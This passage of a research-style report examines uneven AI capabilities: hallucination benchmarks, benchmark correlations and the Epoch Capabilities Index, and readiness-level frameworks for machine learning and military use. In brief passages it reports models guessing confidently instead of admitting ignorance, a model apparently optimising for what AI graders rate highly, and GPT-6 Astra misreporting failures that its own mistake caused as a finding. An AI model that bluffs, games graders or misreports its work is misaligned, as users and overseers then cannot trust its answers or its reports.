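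This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent and that the model never corrects its own mistakes, though agents often can. But if errors are systematic, as Jo and Wilson argue, failures won't be spread evenly across jobs. A model with a 50% success rate might finish the same half of its jobs every time. Running each job repeatedly would reveal this pattern, which would benefit a buyer whose jobs all fall in the half the model finishes.

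### What models do when they don't know

Two models with similar general scores can behave very differently when they don't know an answer. AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2025) tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A later version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. Both versions let a model decline to answer.

The firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partly or declined to answer. A rate of 100% would mean that the model never admitted ignorance.

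In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort is 4%. The different effort settings can hardly be the main reason for such a gap between two leading models.

GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the firm's general index and second to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of factual questions answered correctly. If it answered 75 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest, it would give about 15 wrong answers. A model that answered only 60 correctly but guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would give one or two. The first model would be better for a quiz team, but a pharmacist who has to catch every wrong answer might prefer the second.

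The combined score that heads the table also hides this. It runs from −100 to 100, and it rises for right answers, falls for wrong ones and doesn't change for declined questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest combined score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the score is simply the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers more often than it declined. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

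Models have made a lot of progress on the test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when it came out in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that as developers made models larger and more obliging, the models gave wrong answers where they would previously have refused. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows that this change is avoidable, though it still occurs in some models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%.

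### Where the unevenness comes from

Explanations for uneven capabilities concern the training data, how developers reward models, or how a task is presented. The quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

The evidence that training data causes this pattern is mostly circumstantial. Zhou and colleagues suggest that as developers add more text, they add more difficult examples and give more weight to authoritative sources, so the model learns less from straightforward examples. This would fit GPT-4's results, which improved on hard items but not on easy ones, but the team didn't test the idea by changing the data. Morris and colleagues think that more or different data might make a model's abilities more even, but they also describe jaggedness as a structural property of current designs. They cite research from 2013 that found built-in blind spots in neural networks. If the blind spots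 come from the way such networks learn, new data may only move them elsewhere.

There is better evidence that rewards affect guessing. In nine cases, Zhou and colleagues could compare a raw model with a version that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The further-trained versions declined to answer far less often and gave many more wrong answers. Because both models in each pair had the same basic training data and design, the later training must account for most of the difference.

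One reason, according to Artificial Analysis, is how tests are scored. If a test awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Developers who train towards the first kind of test will get models that guess. The tendency can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but the set of questions had changed since GPT-6 Astra was tested, so those two models' figures aren't strictly comparable.

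The main suspected cause of unevenness in general is training on checkable rewards. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics or code, and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. Models could plausibly then improve faster in subjects with an automatic check than in those without one. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase unevenness, and they propose measuring it but haven't done so. Mowshowitz's impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly also fits this explanation. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare one model with and without this training.

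Experiments on the form of a task are the easiest to run because testers need to change only the input, as with the two versions of 3913 plus 92. On visual tasks, Zhang and colleagues' agents did better when they wrote image-analysis code, which suggests that some of the trouble lies in getting information out of an image and that the reasoning afterwards is often sound. This improvement doesn't explain why counting is so much harder than telling fine details apart, since both tasks start from an image.

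### How much poor testing explains

Testers sometimes cause these failures by writing a bad prompt, withholding tools the model would have in practice, or asking a faulty question. A sceptic could argue that such mistakes explain many of the failures. Some of these mistakes can be roughly quantified.

Bad prompts explain much of the failure of older, raw models on easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that some of these models could do easy tasks only when the prompt was carefully worded. Models with further training were less sensitive to wording but still made mistakes on easy items. The results from the consultants are also a reason not to expect too much from better prompting. Those who received a short overview of prompting did worse on the brand strategy case than those who didn't, though a thorough course was not tested.

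Missing tools can explain much more. Almost all of GPT-6 Astra's failures on ARC-AGI-3 disappeared when OpenAI's set-up replaced ARC Prize's standard software, although other things may have differed too. On Zhang and colleagues' visual tasks, the best agent with code still failed a little over half as often as the best unaided model.

Faulty questions seem to be the weakest explanation, at least in tests with a human baseline. People missed 6.9% of the everyday scenes. Even if all of those misses were due to faulty questions, and GPT-6 Astra missed the same questions, removing them would raise its score only from 53.6% to about 58%, still far below the human score. The way researchers choose their questions distorts the results more. Because Su and colleagues kept only questions that models didn't already answer reliably, their counting result shows only that there are many questions people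 find easy and GPT-6 Astra gets wrong. It doesn't show how often a user would run into one, which depends on what the user asks it to count.

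## Evidence that AI abilities rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects. For example, anyone who knew only GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score could have guessed that it would also write good code. However, the model has trouble counting objects in a picture. The correlation between scores is the best argument for rating AI on a single scale, because one number could then stand in for dozens of scores.

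### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation. The median across all pairs was 0.73. (The analysis covers 17 benchmarks by one count and 15 by another.) The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test would.

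Some pairs of tests may have had as few as five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated tests would still show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so a single pair is weak evidence. The median of more than a hundred pairs varies much less by chance.

A bigger problem is that newer models are better at almost everything. One of the benchmarks, from the evaluation group METR, estimates how long a task a model can complete, and its results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Nearly any test would rank those models in the same order. Similarly, spelling and long jump results would correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen, because older children are better at both, but much more weakly among ten-year-olds. Choosing between two models released in the same month is like comparing children of the same age, and Epoch AI warns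 that benchmarks covering only a short period may disagree more about the ranking.

### How much one number captures

Principal component analysis tests how far one number can replace many scores. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variance (how widely the models' scores spread). The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variance.

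The first component's share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share is:

*(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k*

If thirty tests were unrelated, the first principal component would explain about 3% of the variance in scores, ignoring chance correlations. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, it would explain about 52%.

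In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the first principal component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, but Epoch AI doesn't state how many models qualified. The largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the fourth tier of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI compared the results with random data of the same shape, only the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce, and the second was borderline.

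Half is a lot for one number to capture. The other half is a mix of measurement noise and real differences between models. Many models had no scores on some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data. This probably makes the models look a little more consistent than they are.

Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that a few hidden factors produce whatever the tests have in common, and that each test also measures something of its own. Studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for profiling AI abilities, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one in the same year. The blog attributes the difference partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble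 tests that cover most human abilities, and AI may need a different set.

Even one strong factor wouldn't prove that models have a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that people's test scores can correlate without one, if each test draws on many small processes and the tests share some of them. AI benchmarks overlap in this way. Kim and colleagues found that even the narrowest of their ten benchmarks, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, depended on more than one ability.

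### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a score. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have results on only some of them, so Epoch AI links the results through the benchmarks that models share. Suppose model A has results on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has results on benchmarks 2 and 3. Their results on benchmark 2 show which model is stronger, and this helps Epoch AI estimate how hard benchmark 3 is compared with benchmark 1.

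*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out this approach. Earlier combined measures of capability include one by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), whose work on observational scaling laws used existing models' scores to predict performance.

The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

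*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without using release dates, developers or computing power. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and reports a 90% range for every other model.

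Epoch AI compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles. In the table, the scores for 140 and 150 are Epoch AI's, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
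| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 169 | 87% | 99% |
| Expected score at ECI 174 | 91% | Over 99% |
| ECI needed for an expected 99% | About 203 | About 167 |

On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Fable 5.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

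The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a five-point lead doesn't make Fable 5.2 3% more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty halfway between the two models, GPT-6 Astra would score 37% and Fable 5.2 would score 63%. On ARC-AGI itself, both models are near the top, so their scores would barely differ. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by METR.

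Gaps of two or three points need more care, because models' published values have changed by that much within months. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a value of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 by November. Epoch AI fits the index to all the data at once, so new results can shift a model's value slightly even if its own scores stay the same.

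### Why perfect correlation can hide a large gap

AI abilities can share a strong common factor even when models fail at easy tasks. Suppose three models each take two tests, scored in standard deviations from the human average. An average person scores 0, a score of 1 is higher than about 84% of people's scores, and a score of −1 is higher than about 16%.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
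| A | −1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |

Scores on the two tasks correlate perfectly. One component explains all the variance, and any sensible index would rank C first, B second and A last. Yet every model is two standard deviations better at task 1 than at task 2. Model C beats 84% of people at task 1 and 16% at task 2, so a company that needs at least average human performance on both can't use any of the three.

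The correlation does not reflect this gap because its calculation begins by subtracting each task's average across the models. Subtracting the averages, 0 and −2, leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both columns, and these values no longer show how the models compare with people.

Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty in the ECI from models' results, so a test that people find trivial gets a high difficulty if models fail it. GPT-6 Astra was right only about half the time on the test of everyday scenes. If Epoch AI added that test to the index, the test's difficulty would probably be close to GPT-6 Astra's ECI value. The model's result would then look normal for its level, even though most adults would find it strange.

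The benchmark correlations are therefore compatible with the failures on easy tasks, because the correlations come from comparing models with one another and jaggedness comes from comparing them with people. A common factor is still useful for forecasting. If the pattern in the example held, a fourth model that scored 2 on task 1 would reach the human average on task 2. But discovering the gap in the first place would require results from both tasks.

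### Which tests count and who trains for them

The strength of the common factor also depends on which benchmarks exist. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy for leading models, and each must produce a score between 0 and 1. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. If models are bad at something nobody has found an easy way to grade, that weakness can't lower the correlations. Specialised models, by contrast, can receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

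Developers can also make scores rise together by preparing models for many tests at once, whether or not the models improve at other tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that training aimed at benchmarks can inflate the index and sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their best results. To limit that bias, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

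Training models specifically for many tests at once could explain the common factor itself. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep one better, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them good at many tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

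The difference matters to anyone rating a model for a new task. In a deep world, a high ECI could give a hospital some reassurance even if no developer had thought about discharge letters, whereas in a contingent world the hospital would need to know whether developers had worked on that kind of writing. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark for some unusual ability that models haven't trained on. If the results followed general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. However, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which abilities qualify.

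### Differences between developers

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis has its largest positive weights on tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks. Its largest negative weights include those on tests of video understanding and on the fourth tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

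Epoch AI takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The evidence is weak because the component barely exceeded chance and the models in that analysis are now old, but newer results also support this view. Epoch AI calculates single-subject versions of the index on the same scale as the general one. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, ahead of Astra, despite being two points behind overall. A software company that chose the model with the higher general score would have bought the one that was weaker at software engineering.

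The ECI's formula doesn't account for such patterns. It predicts each score from one capability value and treats the remainder as random noise. Jo and Wilson reject that assumption for AI models. They also describe an alternative from psychometrics, in which a task requires several separate skills and someone who lacks one of them will normally fail. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction, so skill at addition doesn't make up for being unable to subtract.

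### Ranking models and certifying them for a task

Certifying a model for a task requires knowing whether it is good enough, not just whether it is better than other models. Even if one factor explained every score perfectly, the ECI needed to pass would differ from task to task. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model with an ECI of 174 should score over 99% on ARC-AGI and only about 91% on WeirdML. By the formula, a model would need an ECI of about 203 to reach 99% on WeirdML, though this is only a rough guide because it extrapolates far beyond existing models. Nobody has estimated a difficulty or a slope for the hospital's discharge letters.

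Hong, Burnham and Bye tried certification on their own work at Epoch AI. They and their colleagues gave six models 11 of its tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place. GPT-6 Astra had also shared first place on the ECI in October, so the index was a good predictor of at least one of the leaders. But both models met only 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

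The individual mistakes show why 65% doesn't mean a task is nearly ready to hand over. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader would have to find this error before any of the rest was useful. Newer models also fell short in Hong's later test.

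Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, from the set because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. When given examples of Epoch AI's style and asked to design a graphic, the same model produced a cluttered one with too much information.

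## Readiness levels rewritten for machine learning and military AI

A capability index ranks models, but a buyer also needs to know whether a model is ready for a particular job. To help with this, several groups have rewritten the nine readiness levels for AI. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, propose a version for machine learning in general. They wanted a process between NASA's, which they thought excessive for most software, and the common practice of fine-tuning a pretrained model on a company's own data and deploying it immediately.

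### Ten levels from theory to maintenance

| Level | Work and data | What the review checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics and ideas; data optional | The head of the research group checks the mathematics and the novelty |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data; rough code | Fellow researchers check scientific rigour |
| 2. Proof of principle | Tests on simulated data or public benchmarks; a formal list of research requirements | Results support the earlier claims, and others can reproduce them |
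| 3. System development | Sturdier prototype code with its own tests | Engineers check software practice and version control |
| 4. Proof of concept | Quick demonstrations on real data from possible applications | Usefulness for at least one application, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5. Capability | Researchers hand over to product developers | All research checks are complete, and everyone agrees on the product's requirements |
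| 6. Application development | Product-quality code; data from new sources; inputs altered to cause errors | Code, legal compliance and ethics |
| 7. Integration | Connection to existing systems; tests of critical scenarios | Data pipelines and test suites |
| 8. Mission-ready | Trials of the final form, including runs beside the live system | Every requirement, followed by a decision on whether to deploy |
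| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and updates | Owners repeat the review at regular intervals |

Unlike NASA's levels, which rank the conditions of a test, these levels rank the stages of a project, so a team has to change its code, its documents and even its members to move up. The team must also have data from the intended use by TRL 4, when a technology on NASA's scale is still in the laboratory.

The team records its results on a TRL Card, which it starts at Level 0 and extends at each level. The card names the project's owners and reviewers and the current versions of the code, model and data. It also lists things developers usually know but don't write down, such as the model's assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases that cause trouble. A separate document lists the requirements and gives each a risk score, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the part's importance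 on a scale of 1 to 10. The whole system gets the level of its least mature part.

Levels 6 and 7 contain the most useful tests for a model with uneven abilities. At Level 6, the team alters inputs in ways that shouldn't change the answer and checks that the model is consistent. At Level 7, Lavin and colleagues recommend metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs compare as they should. For example, shuffling the lines of an invoice shouldn't change the total, so a tester can spot a failure without knowing the right total. But the team has to think of each relation before it can test it, so it may overlook a weakness that no person would expect.

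Projects can also move down, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Engineers may discover a technical gap, such as a vision algorithm that works only with a kind of camera the product won't have. Reviewers may send a part back, often because budgets or priorities have changed. The process also specifies some switchbacks in advance. Anyone who changes a component of a deployed system must take it back to Level 7 or earlier. A technology that goes back loses its level and has to pass the reviews again.

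Most projects start with an existing model at about Level 3 or 4. This is allowed, but the team can't skip any levels after that. Lavin and colleagues advise against going back to a level the team never completed, because the team may not be equipped for the work. This is a problem for anyone who buys a foundation model. If a hospital brings in GPT-6 Astra at Level 4 and finds that it misreads tables, the hospital can't send the model back to Level 2 for more research, but it can change the instructions, add a tool or try another model.

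### One algorithm and two inspection jobs

The most instructive of Lavin and colleagues' cases began as pure mathematics. At Levels 0 and 1, researchers studied ways to represent data on curved surfaces and found that one kind of geometry sorted unlabelled data into its natural hierarchy. Reviewers suggested trying this on images. At Level 2, the team made synthetic images with specific features and found the method could pick out the unusual ones, so they decided to develop it further.

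Between Levels 3 and 5, the team settled on using the system to find defects in metal surfaces and to examine slides of brain tissue for cancer. The reviews added requirements that developers often leave until late, including confidence scores and a role for human experts. They also identified a risk that users would mainly show the system the images they found hardest, which would skew the data it learned from. Specialists warned that the usual balance between false alarms and missed cases was wrong for some rare anomalies.

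After Level 5 the two products separated. The manufacturing product went smoothly through Levels 6 to 9, but when the team moved it from one setting to another, the change in data significantly affected the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team added an automatic check for this. It later returned the product from Level 9 to Level 4, as planned, to bring in feedback and new research, and added video inspection. Work on the medical product continued at Level 6 while researchers consulted clinicians about better ways to process the data. The team then handed the product to a pharmaceutical company, which was to build it into its own software.

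The same algorithm could therefore be at different levels for metal and for brain tissue. Even within manufacturing, a good result in one place didn't fully carry over to the next. A NASA-backed network of meteor cameras had similar trouble with fireflies and other insects at its stations in Australia and New Zealand.

The cases are weak evidence that the framework works. Its designers report the cases themselves, give no error rates for the inspection products, and don't compare the cases with similar projects that didn't use the levels. The claim that a team would have missed a problem under another process is plausible but untested.

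### Five gates for military AI

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), Browne, a US Air Force test pilot and programme manager, and Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argue that the ordinary scale can give commanders false confidence. They say an AI system can reach TRL 7, with a prototype that has worked in real use, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a system that recognises targets well in clear weather may fail in fog, and a single field demonstration might not reveal this weakness.

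A strict assessor could reply that fog is part of the operational environment, so a prototype that has flown only in clear weather never reached TRL 7. This reply works well for fog, which everyone knows about and can include in the test plan, but it works poorly when the model is sensitive to something that people don't notice.

Browne and Bailey keep the idea of staged readiness but add five criteria.

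Alignment means that the system stays within its commanders' intentions, the law and the rules of engagement. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, must not attack inside a no-strike zone even if it detects a target there. Testers try to provoke forbidden actions, and the system fails if they succeed. Justified confidence means having enough evidence of reliable performance, including under stress and in unusual conditions. Gathering that evidence might take thousands of simulated flights. An error rate of 5% could be tolerable for a system that makes recommendations but not for one that controls a weapon.

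Data readiness concerns the examples used for training and testing. A drone trained only on summer images would get a low rating for winter operations. Governance covers accountability, version control, monitoring after deployment, a way to shut the system down, and contract terms that let the military inspect and update what it has bought. Human readiness means operators know the system's limits, trust it neither too much nor too little, and can step in.

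A system must meet a minimum standard on each criterion, so excellent test results can't make up for untrained operators. But in an urgent case, commanders may deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided they know about the shortfall and take steps to limit the risk. Browne and Bailey say that a low score on alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment.

Browne and Bailey don't set the minimums. A language model that made things up in 10% of trials would fail, but they don't say what rate would pass. Two honest teams could choose different thresholds, as the Army and its contractors seem to have done with the missile interceptor. Browne and Bailey want independent evaluators, which would help with bias but not with a missing threshold. They also haven't tried the framework on an actual system, so nobody knows how closely two teams of evaluators would agree.

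The five criteria separate evidence by type rather than by task. If a model summarises well but counts badly, both results fall under justified confidence, and evaluators who give that criterion a single mark must combine the two. The framework therefore makes it easier to see that the operators are the weak point than that counting is.

Browne and Bailey avoid most of this problem by limiting the framework to narrow AI, systems that perform specific tasks under human supervision. Their examples include software that analyses language for intelligence officers, so a large language model could qualify if its users kept it to one task, but a general assistant wouldn't. A general assistant would also be hard to assess against the data criterion, because the buyer of a commercial model normally can't examine its training data.

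### The Pentagon's plan for generative AI

The US Department of Defense planned a scale for general language models. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima, a group within its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to study generative AI. In *Maturity Model Opening Remarks*, the office's chief technology officer, Streilein (2024), presented a method for rating a language model for a particular use. Assessors would list the capabilities the use required, decide how far success depended on each one, and then rate the model against those needs. The required confidence would also depend on the use; firing a weapon, for instance, would require much more than military planning.

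By March 2024, officials were describing a simpler scheme. Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024) reports that version 1.0 would have five levels, inspired by those for self-driving cars, to show how far a model could ensure accuracy and completeness without human help. It would include test datasets and a procedure for introducing a model of a given level into someone's work. Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, told Congress that people had claimed level 5 but "we're really at level three", with a few at level 4.

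Martell's remark puts all of generative AI at one level, while under the approach in Streilein's slides, the same model could be rated adequate for one use and inadequate for another. That approach handles uneven ability much better, but it requires a separate assessment for each use, and the task force was already looking at more than 200 uses.

Measurement was also difficult. Streilein's slides describe an early experiment with SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks a model the same question repeatedly and treats inconsistent answers as a sign that the model is making things up. One version of its score was only minimally related to accuracy as judged by human experts, and another version was unrelated. The score could be calculated quickly, but a maturity level based on it would have been nearly useless for those tasks.

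The same slides include a calculation by Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which shows why the use matters even if the model's error rate stays the same. It assumes that a person checks each answer and asks again until one is acceptable:

*speed-up = chance of an acceptable answer × time for a person alone / (time for the model + time to check)*

The last column of the table follows from Johnson's timings and this formula.

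| Task | Person alone | Model | Checking | Acceptable answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short script | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 11% |
| Summarise ten pages | 45 minutes | 20 seconds | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Extract details from a case note | 34 seconds | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | Impossible |

Streilein named summarizing documents among the most promising uses, but by these figures even a model that got every summary right would make the work only about 1.5 times as fast. Johnson warns that the timings come from very few people, all fairly skilled, and that less skilled users might gain more. The formula also treats each new attempt as independent, which overstates the gain if a model's errors are systematic.

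The CDAO promised version 1.0 for the end of June 2024. Inside Defense also reported a plan to release an initial version for comment within a month. No released version has turned up in the office's public documents. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from December, recommends closing the task force as a separate unit and doesn't mention a maturity model. The publication list in CDAO's *Resources* doesn't include one either, although its newest entries date from January 2025. The office may have kept a version for internal use, but it hasn't publicly explained what happened.

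CDAO published other resources instead. Its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a toolkit that gives project leaders assessments and tools for using generative AI responsibly. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* helps military organisations judge whether they are ready to adopt AI, rather than whether a model is ready for them to use.

Meanwhile, the department went ahead with adopting AI. Its January 2026 strategy gave the CDAO seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil, a platform that offers generative AI to the department's staff (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). More than a million people had used the platform by February, when the department announced that it would add ChatGPT (Harper, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*, 2026).

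### Scales for services and organisations

China has gone further towards an official scale. *GB/T 45288.3-2025* (2025) is a recommended national standard for assessing the maturity of large-model services, such as running a model for customers or adapting one to their needs. A companion standard in the same series, Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型* (2025), covers testing the performance of the models themselves, with separate measures for understanding and generation. Outside assessors can rate providers using the Internet Society of China's standard for large models in government, ISC (2025), which draws on the service maturity standard.

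Most of the new scales rate organisations that use AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations* describes one with eight dimensions, such as workforce, data and operations, and five levels from "exploratory" to "future-ready". The framework's developers reviewed more than 100 earlier efforts to measure AI maturity. Another scale for organisations was due out in June 2026, according to ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*.

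In August, GAO rated itself on the five pillars of its *AI Strategy* (2026): governance, choosing uses that serve the agency's mission, data and infrastructure, workforce, and monitoring. Each pillar can be rated foundational, developing or advanced. GAO rated governance as developing and data as foundational, and rated none of the five as advanced. It based the governance rating partly on a new charter for its AI Council, a restored post of chief technology officer and a yearly risk assessment. These would all remain in place if GAO replaced its language model with one that couldn't add, so the governance rating wouldn't change.

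The rating is also provisional. GAO does not yet have measures for each pillar, though it plans to develop them before it updates the strategy in 2027. It has therefore rated itself on much looser evidence than the page-by-page test results it wants from weapons programmes. Looser evidence is reasonable for planning an agency's next steps.

### From summaries to calculations

Suppose a military supply office buys a general model to summarise maintenance reports. The office tests it on hundreds of reports, trains its staff and deploys it. A few months later, an officer pastes in the same kind of report and asks how many spare parts to order. The model may well get this right, since leading models are good at mathematics. But the office has tested only whether the model's summaries are accurate, not whether it can copy forty quantities out of a badly formatted table and add them up.

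Lavin and colleagues' process would catch the change if someone proposed the calculations as a new application. The team would then need a new demonstration on real examples, and its tests at Level 7 would cover wrong totals. But the officer hasn't proposed anything. The rule that sends a deployed system back to Level 7 applies to changes in its components, and neither the model nor the software has changed. Monitoring might not help either, because the reports look the same as before. To notice the difference automatically, the office would have to monitor what people ask for as well as the documents they supply. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the next periodic review, which would catch the change only if someone looked at the requests.

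Continuous monitoring under Browne and Bailey's framework would probably detect the error later. A new kind of failure leads to a reassessment, but a wrong total can look as plausible as a right one, so the first sign might be a shortage of parts. Human readiness offers some earlier protection, since an officer who knew that the office had tested only summaries might have asked before relying on the answer. The framework also fits the general assistant only as long as staff use it for one job, and the chat window doesn't restrict them to that job.

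Streilein's original method would treat the calculation as a separate use with its own list of capabilities, including reading tables and arithmetic. It would catch the change as long as someone submitted the new use for assessment. The five-level version could easily miss it, because an officer who had heard that the model was at level 3 might assume that the rating covered arithmetic too. Streilein did want users to check every answer, which would protect the office if the officer added up the forty quantities.

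An organisational score would not reflect the change. GAO's own procedures are more useful than its score. The agency pilots all broad uses and runs continuing quality checks on narrower uses under an approved application. Under similar procedures, the supply office might treat the calculation as a narrow use of an approved assistant and skip a new pilot. A reviewer who compared the answer with the report could still catch the wrong total, but would not learn how often such totals are wrong.

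The older rule that GAO applies to hardware, that a new use needs a new rating, would be enough if the office recognised the calculation as a new use. To catch unrecognised uses, someone could sort a sample of requests by task each month and compare them with the uses on the TRL Card. The office would then find the calculations even if every officer thought they were only using the summary tool.

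### A checklist for developers

Lavin and colleagues would object to judging their levels by how well the levels measure ability. They compare the framework to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot" and say that much of its value comes from the moves between levels, when a team has to stop and show its work. A checklist makes a crew less likely to forget the flaps, but it doesn't measure how well the aircraft flies.

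Machine learning projects need such discipline. Lavin and colleagues cite a review by Roberts and colleagues that considered more than 2,000 studies of machine learning for COVID-19 and found no model fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods, bias or both. Project reviews that required suitable data and independent checks might have fixed some of those projects or stopped them earlier, though better mathematics wouldn't have fixed them.

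This is a good defence when a team uses the levels to run its own project, but it is less convincing when people see the number without the card. Lavin and colleagues hope everyone from engineers to salespeople and executives will use the levels as a common language, and a customer who hears "Level 9" from a salesperson is likely to take it as a promise about performance. The defence covers only part of Browne and Bailey's framework, since justified confidence is a judgement about how well a system performs. It doesn't apply to the Pentagon's plan at all. Martell told Congress there was a gap "between the science and the marketing" of generative AI, and his office couldn't have closed it without measuring what the models could do.

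## Rating readiness separately for narrow and broad uses

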